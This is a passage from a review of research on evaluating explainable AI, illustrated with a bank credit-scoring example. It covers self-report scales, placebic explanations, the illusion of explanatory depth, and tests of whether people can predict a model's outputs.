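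Search engine users hold similar views. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, cite earlier research in which people valued explanations for complex or critical searches but saw no need for them when the task was simple or the answer unambiguous. These views are about what people want, but they are consistent with the DARPA programme's finding that explanations helped people only on difficult tasks.

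Automated driving is a good setting for testing whether surprise creates a need for explanation, because passengers can see the car do something unexpected. In *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020), Shen and colleagues showed people driving videos and asked how necessary an explanation of the car's behaviour would be. People tended to agree that near-crashes called for one, but disagreed about ordinary driving and about events that were unusual but not dangerous. Their answers also varied with the type of driver. Gregor and Benbasat's claim that anomalies create a need for explanation therefore holds best when the anomaly is also a threat, while the need after milder surprises depends on the viewer.

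In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo and colleagues measured which messages drivers preferred and how well they drove with them. In a driving simulator, the car played a message before braking by itself. Some drivers heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Drivers preferred the reason alone, and they drove better with it than with the description alone. They drove most safely with both messages, but the combination also left them with more negative feelings. Choosing a message based only on drivers' preferences would therefore have led to a less safe choice.

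Drivers have very little time to take in a message, but time pressure can also change which explanation people want at home. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) tested this with six scenes in a smart environment, some of them urgent. After each scene, participants could choose a causal explanation of what the system had done, a counterfactual one, or no explanation. They favoured causal explanations when time was short, partly because the wording was simpler, and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. In the scenes where nobody could have changed the relevant conditions, the two explanations differed only in wording. The study was small and measured only preference. Still, a loan officer with a queue to get through and an applicant with a problem to solve differ in the same way.

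Familiarity with an AI system probably makes people ask for fewer explanations, but this may be because they trust the system more, rather than because they understand it. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish health professionals rate their trust in an AI system across 16 written scenarios. A familiar interface raised trust more than any other factor, with a coefficient of 0.71, compared with 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy. If the bank retrains its credit model but keeps the old screen, its officers may keep trusting the scores even though their understanding of the model is out of date. They would need an explanation more than before, but nothing on the screen would prompt them to ask for one.

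### Can a profile predict the need?

The bank could more easily decide who needs an explanation if it could tell from facts it already has, such as age. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users' Explainability Needs in Software Change with Mood?*, looked for such predictors in a survey about everyday software. The 66 people in their analysis expressed 240 needs for explanation. About half concerned how to do something with the software, and another third why it behaved as it did. The respondents also gave their age and gender and filled in a questionnaire about their usual mood and how quickly it changed.

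Age, gender and mood predicted little about how many needs a person expressed. The total number of needs had a correlation of −0.09 with age, −0.02 with general mood and 0.14 with how changeable a person's mood was. Men and women did not differ significantly. Obaidi and colleagues tested 28 possible relationships, including some between mood and demographics, and two were statistically significant. People with more changeable moods expressed more needs about the user interface (0.33), and older people expressed fewer (−0.25).

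Even these two results are doubtful. With 28 tests at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one or two to be significant by chance, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for all 28. Both are also based on the smallest category in the survey, the interface, which accounted for only ten of the 240 needs.

The absence of other correlations is only limited evidence that none exist. With 66 people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.24 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed modest relationships. The respondents came from the researchers' own contacts, LinkedIn and a university message board, and more than half were 30 or younger. They also reported only the needs they were aware of. Still, the study makes it unlikely that age, gender or mood predicts people's needs well enough to replace asking them.

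Ríos-Díaz found a similar pattern for trust. Health professionals differed widely in their initial trust in medical AI, but demographics explained only about 6% of the variation among people not used to fit the model. Trust is not the same as a need for explanation, though designers would struggle to predict either from demographics.

Knowledge, task and situation seem more promising than demographics for predicting what explanation someone needs, since the studies that varied them found larger differences. But these factors interact. A radiologist may gain little from marks on an X-ray and more from step-by-step reasoning, and a patient may want to know everything about one decision and nothing about another. A designer would therefore have to ask users or observe them in the situation, and then test whether an explanation tailored to them works better than one written for everyone.

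### The cost of an explanation nobody needed

The bank has reason to consider who needs an explanation before showing one to everybody, because explanations take time to read and can do harm. Obaidi and colleagues cite research in which misplaced or unnecessary explanations increased users' cognitive load (the mental effort a task demands) and caused stress. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 clinicians made diagnoses with a conversational AI that presented its explanations in different ways. The presentation affected how long they took, how much mental effort they reported and how much they trusted the system. It had no significant effect on their accuracy, but with only 22 participants the study could have missed a moderate effect.

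Extra information can help people without burdening them. Kim and colleagues, in *What and When to Explain?* (2023), drove passengers on real roads and displayed what the car had detected around it, either constantly or only when the traffic was risky. The display improved passengers' reported trust and awareness of the situation without adding to their mental load. This may be because a picture of the road takes less effort to absorb than a paragraph about a credit score, and a passenger has little else to do.

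A more serious problem is that explanations can make people less careful. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 people use an AI assistant built into a web browser to look up health information and plan a day out. When the assistant cited its sources, participants found the answers more trustworthy but often felt no need to check the citations, so an explanation can persuade people even if they don't read it. In an experiment by Sadeghi and colleagues, described in Obaidi and colleagues' study of app knowledge, 162 people received predictions on a task where they could hardly judge the answers themselves. Those who also saw misleading explanations trusted the system more and moved their own predictions closer to its output than those who saw only the predictions.

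Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, of whom 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, which shows that a strong wish for explanations gave these physicians little protection against wrong answers. The figure doesn't prove that the explanations did harm, because some participants might have trusted the same diagnoses without them.

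Suppose an officer at the bank handles 60 applications a day and spends 30 seconds reading each explanation, or half an hour in total. If the officer would have correctly followed 57 of the scores anyway, at most three of the explanations could have prevented a mistake, and the other 57 took up 95% of the time. The officer may not be able to tell in advance which three to read, because a wrong score can look as ordinary as a right one.

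## Can people report how well they understand?

The cheapest way for the bank to check whether its explanations work is to ask the people who read them. It can give the same short survey to applicants, loan officers and auditors. But the survey measures how well people think they understand, and they may be wrong.

### From a feeling to a score

In psychology, a scale is a questionnaire that measures a construct. Respondents mark how strongly they agree with each of its statements, called items, usually by choosing one of five or seven options. The researcher turns the answers into numbers, reverses the scores for negative statements so that a high score always means the same thing, and adds or averages them.

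The arithmetic is simple, but showing that the items measure what they should takes much more work. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, carried out most of the usual validation steps. Their scale measures how well people think they understand a single feature, such as a credit score, before anyone has built a model or an explanation. An applicant who doesn't know what a credit score is will get little from an explanation that mentions one.

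Rossberg and colleagues drew their first items from research on what users want to know and from older questionnaires. Six experts criticised the draft and proposed additions, five lay people discussed the wording in two focus groups, and 89 people commented on each item in a pilot study. That left 28 items. The researchers included some with nearly the same meaning so that they could test which wording worked best.

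Next, 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from medicine, hiring and lending. The researchers ran an exploratory factor analysis on half of these people's answers. This method groups items whose answers rise and fall together across respondents into a few factors. Items that fit no factor, or more than one, are candidates for removal. They then used a confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same grouping fitted the other half's answers.

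The result was two scales, one with eight items for numerical features and one with nine items for categorical features. Each scale has two factors. The first is about the feature itself, with items such as "I know what this feature measures," and the second is about using the feature for the prediction, with items such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome."

Suppose an applicant rates the feature "credit score" on the numerical scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The applicant gives 2, 4, 4, 4 and 5 to the five items about the feature, and 3, 4 and 2 to the three items about its use. The mean of all eight ratings is 3.5. The feature's understandability score is the average of these means across many applicants.

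Researchers also report a scale's reliability, which here means how consistently people answer its items. The most common measure, Cronbach's alpha, compares how much people's total scores vary with how much their answers to the separate items vary. If people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest, total scores vary more and alpha approaches 1, while unrelated answers give an alpha near 0. Rossberg and colleagues used a related coefficient, McDonald's omega, and found values between 0.84 and 0.92. Such values show that the items have something in common, but it may not be understanding. They also don't show that people would give the same answers a month later, which the study did not test.

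The items on the second factor give some reason for doubt, because they ask whether the feature should be used, is important and is fair. An applicant may understand that the bank uses postcodes but object to it, and the objection will lower the understandability score. One focus-group participant wanted the scale to cover bias and fairness, and the discussion used postcodes in mortgage decisions as an example. The researchers rejected the idea on the grounds that fairness had nothing to do with understanding, yet the final scale has an item on whether the feature's influence is fair. Their analysis also found that a single factor fitted the answers very badly. The applicant above gave the feature a mean of 3.8 and its use a mean of 3.0, and the overall score of 3.5 hides the difference.

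### Asking about the whole explanation

With older scales, users rate the explanation instead of its ingredients. The best known is probably the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which measures how well users feel they understand the system. In the version printed in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), users rate seven statements on a five-point scale, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail", "seems complete" and "is useful to my goals".

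To validate an earlier draft of their scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting, most of them computer scientists and other researchers, whether each of nine items was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Both "essential" and "useful" counted in an item's favour, so the standard was fairly low. Different groups of experts averaged between 0.43 and 0.60 on an index of agreement from −1 to 1, with a recommended minimum of 0.50. Many experts found an item about irrelevant details confusing, and the 2023 version leaves it out. Cronbach's alpha was 0.86, but it was apparently calculated from these experts' answers, not from users' ratings of an explanation.

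The scale also has to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Hoffman and colleagues had eight students and junior researchers rate explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasting. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that, with eight people, fell just short of statistical significance. The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse, contained irrelevant details and were partly false. A harder test would use an explanation that reads well but has no real content.

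Hoffman's group measures satisfaction separately from what it calls the goodness of an explanation, which it assesses with a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions. The wording is almost the same as in the satisfaction scale, and the main difference is who answers. Researchers who did not build the system fill in the checklist by looking at the explanation alone, while users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system. An outside reviewer might answer yes to all seven questions about the bank's explanation, while a busy loan officer might still find it too long to be useful.

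The System Causability Scale (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) has ten items. Causability is Holzinger's term for how well an explanation helps a particular user understand causes in a particular context. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, some items concern the timing of explanations and others concern their detail, their completeness or how easily people can learn to understand them, so the scale mixes the goodness of an explanation with the user's satisfaction. The scale was modelled on a "quick and dirty" usability questionnaire from 1996, and Rossberg and colleagues argue that its design put brevity ahead of validity. They also adapted one of its phrases, "I think that most people". Anyone who answers an item with that wording is guessing about other people's understanding as well as reporting their own.

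### How much of a rating is about the rater?

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (*Improving Explanations*, 2026) tried to improve explanations with their Feature Understandability Scale. Their pilot had 54 usable responses about two datasets, one for predicting which phone customers would switch to another company and the other for predicting from medical measurements who smokes. Most features got middling scores. People rated "partner", in the phone data, and "hearing (left)", in the medical data, as the hardest to understand. Presumably everyone knew what those words meant but not how they were recorded in the data. The researchers suggest that some respondents may have chosen neutral answers because they were bored or didn't want to admit ignorance, although the features may also have all been fairly easy.

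In the follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) trained two models on each dataset. One used the five most informative features, and the other used the five that people had rated most understandable from a shortlist of informative ones. The models were about equally accurate.

Whether people found explanations with understandable features easier to understand depended on how the researchers asked. When 59 people rated explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the understandable features raised the average by 1.03 points for the phone data and 0.08 points for the medical data. Neither difference was significant. Another 60 people saw the explanations in pairs and picked the one they understood better. They picked the one with the understandable features 185 times out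 of 300 for the phone data and 200 times out of 300 for the medical data, and both results were significant.

The ratings were noisy because some people consistently give higher marks than others. After setting aside the effect of explanation type, these differences between participants accounted for 55% of the variation in ratings for the phone data and 80% for the medical data. So if applicants at one branch of the bank rate their explanations half a point higher than applicants at another, the explanations may be no better.

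A forced choice is more sensitive because everyone compares the same two explanations directly. But it shows only which one people prefer, not by how much, and people have to pick one even if they see hardly any difference. Rossberg and colleagues also note that they measured subjective understanding and that future studies might test comprehension instead.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

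There is good evidence that most people overestimate how well they understand things. A large enough sample averages out differences between generous and strict raters, but it doesn't remove an error that most people make in the same direction. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of these devices work, and rated themselves again. Their second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the devices had shown them that they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil named this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

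The drop was smaller when people were tested on facts, procedures or the plots of films, which suggests that it wasn't just the effect of doing a demanding task. People seem especially bad at judging whether they know how something works, perhaps because they can recognise a device, use it and name its parts without thinking about the mechanism. This is a problem for AI explanations, because many of them are about how something works.

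Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. According to the summary by Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) in *Beyond Satisfaction*, people who saw explanations of individual predictions felt that they understood the model, although those explanations were not enough to understand it. The effect was strongest among people who were not experts in the subject. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after a test of their mental model. At the bank, an applicant might feel well informed after reading that late payments took off 12 points, then less so when asked how many points one more late payment would take off.

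The lower rating may not be the accurate one, since a difficult test could also shake the confidence of someone who had understood the explanation well. But the drop shows that the same person can rate the same explanation differently depending on what the researcher asked them to do first. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that people can correct their overestimates by putting their understanding into words. If a survey asked applicants to explain the refusal before rating the explanation, their answers would therefore probably be more cautious, but the survey would take longer to fill in.

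### Explanations that carry no information

A more direct way to test self-reports is to give some people a "placebic" explanation, which contains nothing useful. The idea goes back to Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978), who found that people accept an empty reason if the favour is small, such as letting someone go first at a photocopier because they "have to make copies". In an early study of AI explanations, Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that placebic explanations in a nutrition app increased trust about as much as real ones.

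Two experiments from 2025 compared placebic explanations with what the researchers call actionable ones, which give people information they can use in later cases. The first, in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), had people solve chess puzzles involving forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. They had up to ten practice puzzles, in which an AI assistant recommended a move when they made a mistake, and then up to five test puzzles without help. One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw placebic explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw actionable ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". People scored higher on a puzzle when they solved it in fewer moves and less time.

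The second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, was about Social Security, the US public pension. Monthly payments are higher for people who start claiming later, so the best age to claim depends on how long someone will live. It also depends on whether they are married. The 189 participants were split into three groups of 63 and chose claiming ages for imaginary people in ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios. During practice, everyone saw the best age after answering. The placebic group also read messages such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run", while the actionable group read that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

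| Group | Average chess score in the test (higher is better) | Average pension error in the test, in years (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0.110 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanation | 0.102 | 3.05 |
| Actionable explanation | 0.129 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. The difference between actionable explanations and no explanation was not significant in chess or in the size of the pension errors, but the actionable group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy in the pension task.

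Participants' ratings did not reflect the difference in what they had learned. In the chess study, neither satisfaction nor the perceived power of the explanations differed significantly between the groups, but with only about 30 people per group, this is weak evidence that they were equally satisfied. The pension study tested for equality directly and found that satisfaction with the AI assistant differed by less than half a point on a seven-point scale between the placebic and actionable groups. A satisfaction survey would have given the bank no reason to choose the kind of explanation that taught people something.

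The chess scores warrant some caution because Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, leaving 208 of the 371 test attempts. Some of the discarded attempts may have come from people who were trying but had not learned the tactics. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and measured how well people learned a task rather than how well they understood an AI model.

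The wording of the questions also matters. The items on satisfaction with the assistant included "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy something without learning from it. Other items in the pension study asked more directly whether the explanations had helped people understand the scenarios. The actionable group rated these somewhat higher, but the difference was not significant, and the researchers could not show that the groups were equal either. So the experiment is good evidence against using enjoyment to measure understanding, but it doesn't show whether people can tell an informative explanation from an empty one when asked directly.

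Some of the ratings were related to performance. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors in the test (a correlation of −0.39), as did people who thought the explanations had helped (−0.32). People may have some insight into their own understanding, or they may just have been reporting how well they had done, since they answered the survey after the test, where they had seen their error and their bonus after every choice. Satisfaction with the assistant had almost no relation to performance (−0.07).

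### Many things called "understanding"

Even an accurate self-report of understanding is hard to interpret unless it is clear what the person was asked about. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI model. They sorted the measurements by what the questions asked, regardless of what the original researchers had called them. Thirty-three of the studies measured understanding, and 12 of those measured more than one kind.

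The review distinguishes understanding an explanation from understanding how the model behaves. A questionnaire about CORONET, a system that helps clinicians decide how urgently patients need care, had items on both. "The scatterplot with all patients is easy to interpret" is about reading a chart. "I understand when and why CORONET may provide the wrong recommendation in some cases" is a much bigger claim, about knowing the system's limits. A clinician could truthfully agree with the first item without knowing when or why CORONET may be wrong.

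This happened in a study of cervical cancer diagnosis that the review covers. Most of the experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the most and least influential features, but did not feel that the charts explained the model. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that understanding an explanation cannot substitute for understanding the model. An applicant at the bank may likewise read a SHAP chart correctly without knowing how the model treats other people with late payments. If the only survey question is "Did you understand?", some applicants will answer about the chart and others about the model, and the average will mix the two.

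Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define each kind of understanding as an ability to interpret something correctly. Yet 17 of the 33 studies they reviewed relied entirely on self-reports, and only two used a questionnaire to test participants' mental models. They found this surprising because people are well known to overestimate their understanding. Part of the reason may be practical. The studies had 34.5 participants on average, mostly with medical training, and busy doctors will more readily rate their own understanding than take a test. Researchers also have to work out a test's correct answers for each AI model.

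### What only the user can report

Self-reports still have some use. Loan officers who find an explanation confusing or tiresome may stop opening it, and then they learn nothing from it. The healthcare review offers some evidence that people's impressions are linked to their willingness to use a system. One study found that the intention to use a system depended on understanding the model's behaviour, and another found that it was correlated with trust. But people don't always do what they intend, so the bank would learn more from counting how often its officers open the explanations.

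Ratings may also be more informative when they come from experts in the task. Shymanski and colleagues cite evidence for this, though their own participants were nearly all novices. An experienced loan officer who calls an explanation incomplete may have noticed that it leaves out a debt, whereas an applicant has little to compare it with. Even so, Buçinca and colleagues (2020) found that ratings do not predict the quality of decisions well, so they are a poor substitute for measuring it.

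For some purposes, a person's own report is the right thing to measure. If the bank wants applicants to feel respected and fairly treated, it has to ask them whether they do, because a test of their knowledge can't measure that. Someone might understand the model completely and feel badly treated because of what they understand. Low ratings can also be useful, even when high ratings are weak evidence of understanding. If most applicants call an explanation incomprehensible, the bank should rewrite it, even if they would do well on a quiz.

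But an empty, or "placebic", explanation can improve such feelings too. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2022) of how people reacted when a moderator removed online comments. Placebic explanations made the decisions seem less biased when the moderator was human, but not when it was an AI. A refused applicant who gets a polite but empty letter signed by a loan officer may therefore feel more fairly treated, whether or not the bank's model is fair.

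## Can people predict what the system will do?

An applicant can rate an explanation highly without knowing how the bank's model would treat a slightly different application. A prediction test checks for that knowledge. The researcher describes a case, asks the participant what the model will output, and compares the answer with the model's actual output. The participant should predict the model's mistakes too, so if the bank's model refuses someone who would have repaid the loan, the right answer is "refuse".

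Doshi-Velez and Kim described two forms of the test. In forward simulation, the participant sees an input, such as a loan application, and guesses the output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees an application and the model's decision, then guesses what the model would decide if the application were different, for example with one more late payment. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted participants to come up with the change themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, supplied the change and asked only for the new output. This is easier to do at scale, and most later studies have done the same.

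People can often predict a good deal without any explanation, so a single accuracy figure reveals little about whether the explanation helped. The usual measure is therefore a difference:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If loan officers predict 70% of the model's decisions correctly without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8 percentage points.

### Two ways to get a misleading score

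If the bank's model approves 80% of applicants, a participant who always predicts "approve" will be right 80% of the time, while one who has studied the model and tries to spot the refusals may be right only 78% of the time. Participants can also do well by ignoring the model and judging who will repay, since a good model will usually agree with them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of an image classifier, counted correct identifications separately from correct predictions of the model's answer, because a person can name a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will get it wrong.

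Hase and Bansal dealt with both shortcuts by balancing the test cases. At the bank, their method would mean using equal numbers of correct approvals, mistaken approvals, correct refusals and mistaken refusals. An officer who always guesses "approve" would then score 50%, as would one who always predicts the correct decision for the applicant. But because mistakes make up half of the test, the score no longer estimates how well an officer would predict an ordinary day's decisions.

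A high starting point also leaves little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 84% gives 0.04 / 0.20, or 0.2, and a rise from 50% to 60% also gives 0.2. The correction makes tests of different difficulty easier to compare, but it becomes unstable when the starting score is near 100%. A rise from 96% to 98% gives 0.5, even though it is only one more correct answer on a 50-question test.

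The other problem is leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer. If participants have to predict the model's decision and the explanation reads "late payments brought the score down to 31", anyone who knows the threshold is 50 will answer correctly. Prediction accuracy would rise a lot even if participants learned nothing about how the model treats late payments. Many real explanations leak this way. LIME's output, for example, normally includes the model's predicted probability.

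Researchers can avoid leakage by explaining some cases and testing people on others. They can also use counterfactual simulation, where they explain the original case and ask people to predict the output for a changed version of it. They still have to choose the change carefully, because the explanation may already contain the answer. If the explanation reads "with two fewer open loans, the score would have been 50" and the question is about two fewer open loans, the participant can copy the answer without understanding the system.

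### Five explanation methods, two clear gains

Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other explanation methods on two models. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a task similar to credit scoring. Anchor gives a rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The prototype method shows a known case that the model treats as similar. The decision-boundary method changes the input step by step until the prediction flips, and the composite method combines the other four.

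Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions in 39 sessions. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered cases, first without and then with explanations of its original predictions.

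Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the system's output about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.53 points. No other improvement was statistically significant, including those from the composite explanations, which participants rated among the best. In general, ratings were a poor guide to whether an explanation helped participants predict the system's output. For the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction.

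Even the two positive results are less certain than they look. Hase and Bansal compared five methods on each kind of data and again on each kind of test. That makes 20 comparisons, and we would expect about one to be significant by chance. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain runs from about 2 points to 20. Participants always made their predictions without explanations first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

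The individual failures are perhaps more informative than the averages. The model had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict how it would class the sentence after a few words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Anchor's rule was that the model predicts "positive" when the word "bittersweet" is present, which didn't help once that word was gone. The prediction became negative, and only 7 of 13 answers were right. Similarly, an applicant who learns that the model refuses people with three late payments can't tell from that rule what it does with people who have two.

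### Simple models that people can see

A bank could also try to make its model predictable by keeping it simple and showing people how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018) tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and participants saw either the weights or only the result. The predicted prices were the same in all four groups for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

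For each apartment in the first experiment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured simulation error, the difference in dollars between the guess and the model's prediction. As expected, it was smallest among people who saw the two-feature model with its weights, since they had everything they needed to work out the prediction. People who saw all eight weights had the largest errors, larger than those of people who saw no weights.

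Being able to predict the simple model did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants. Yet those who saw the simple model with its weights strayed from its predictions as much as those who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. Everyone who had a model overestimated the price, and people who could see the weights corrected its price less than those who could not.

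The second experiment found the same result with prices typical of the whole United States, but the third and fourth make it less discouraging. In the third, participants estimated each price before they were introduced to the model, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights practically disappeared. The weights had probably distracted participants from the apartment itself. A loan officer busy checking a model's arithmetic might similarly overlook an income with an extra zero.

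### Heatmaps, and what later work has changed

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) applied the forward test to image classifiers, with data from 1,150 people. The explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's output. Each participant belonged to only one group, to rule out practice effects, and saw heatmaps only while learning, to rule out leakage. Each of the three rounds had five example images followed by seven test images. Participants could look back at the examples because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember the examples in that study.

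One group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the model. This control, like a placebic explanation, shows whether people do better just because they have something extra to look at.

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second used a model that sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used a model that often confused two kinds of fox. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round for three of the six heatmap methods.

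| Heatmap during learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Saliency | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Heatmaps helped on the first two tasks, though the best method differed between them, and no method helped significantly with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the model uses but not what about that part matters. People can easily recognise snow when it is highlighted, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show them whether its shape, colour or size matters. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

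Each method's Utility score is people's prediction accuracy with explanations divided by their accuracy without them. When accuracy without explanations is already high, the same normalised gain produces a lower score. A rise from 50% to 60% scores 1.2 and a rise from 80% to 84% scores 1.05, although each removes a fifth of the errors. Utility scores from tasks of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare.

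Colin and colleagues also found that the heatmaps most faithful to the model, according to a common automatic score, were not the ones that helped people most. But the heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity, so the comparison could not show whether faithfulness itself matters to users.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of correctness by using an invented model. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) hidden among random bumps, and a heatmap marking its location. Participants could see the heatmap during the test without being given the answer, because it showed where to look but not which class the curve belonged to. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right spot.

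After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted 20 more. On average, they got 69% right with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% with heatmaps that were 85% correct, 54.4% with those that were 70% correct and 52.5% with those that were 55% correct. Guessing would give 50%. The difference between the top two groups was inconclusive. More faithful heatmaps therefore helped people predict, but perhaps not every improvement that an automatic score can detect will help them.

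Few participants scored near the 69% average. With fully correct heatmaps, some predicted very well and others stayed close to chance. Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. Baer and colleagues could not tell why some people failed even with fully correct heatmaps. It may be the fox problem again, since participants had to work out for themselves what to look for in the highlighted area. If the bank saw an average like this, it might conclude that its explanation helps everybody a little, when it helps some applicants a lot and others hardly at all.

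### How wrong is a wrong prediction?

In all these accuracy figures, a prediction that is nearly right scores the same as one that is far off. This matters most when the system has many possible outputs, because nearly every prediction is wrong and people's scores barely differ. Koujalgi and colleagues (2024) proposed several measures that give credit for coming close. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) used one of them in *Loss in Value* to find out which users an explanation helped and when.

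Their 69 participants predicted the moves of an AI that played an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. For every possible move, the AI estimates its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The loss in value is

loss = value of the move the AI chose − value of the move the participant predicted

where both values are the AI's own estimates, and Hamid and colleagues ignored the sign. Suppose the AI plays a move it values at 60. A participant who predicted a move valued at 55 has a loss of 5, and one who predicted a move valued at −20 has a loss of 80. If two moves are equally good and the AI happens to pick the other one, the loss is zero.

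Thirty-four participants saw the original explanations, and 35 saw a version that the designers had revised to suit people with different ways of solving problems. Each participant made 17 predictions over three games. When the researchers scored the predictions as right or wrong, the two versions seemed to differ on only one move, the last. They found visible differences on six moves when they scored the predictions by loss in value instead.

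The revised version included a list of the AI's top five options for its previous move, and over a third of the people who used this version singled out the list as useful. On three of the six moves, the game was still going in the same direction, and the list helped people because a move from it was usually a good prediction. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date, but people kept choosing from it and were misled.

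Hamid and colleagues then divided participants by how they solve problems. One group had at least three of five traits, such as avoiding risk with technology, having less confidence than their peers, and wanting to gather full information before acting. The revised explanations made only this group's predictions worse on one move and helped only this group on another. On the last move, they improved one group's predictions and made the other's worse. Scoring predictions only as right or wrong hid three of the six differences for this group and two of four for the other participants. It also hid that women's predictions were significantly closer to the AI's choices than men's with both versions of the explanations.

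Apart from the difference between men and women, these findings about who benefited are mostly patterns the researchers read off charts without testing for significance. Splitting 69 people by version and again by style leaves small groups, and with 17 moves to compare, some differences will appear by chance. These patterns are good reasons to run another study, but the bank shouldn't redesign its explanations because of them.

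The measure also uses the AI's values, which may differ from the user's. Suppose the bank asks people to predict scores. Someone who guesses 20 when the score is 31 is off by 11 but still correctly predicts a refusal. Someone who guesses 51 when the score is 49 is off by only 2 but would wrongly tell the applicant to expect a loan.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in plain words. An explanation may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer, but people can still test it by asking related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on such expectations. Precision is the share of expectations that match the model's answers. Generality is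 the variety of questions to which the explanation applies, calculated as one minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions.

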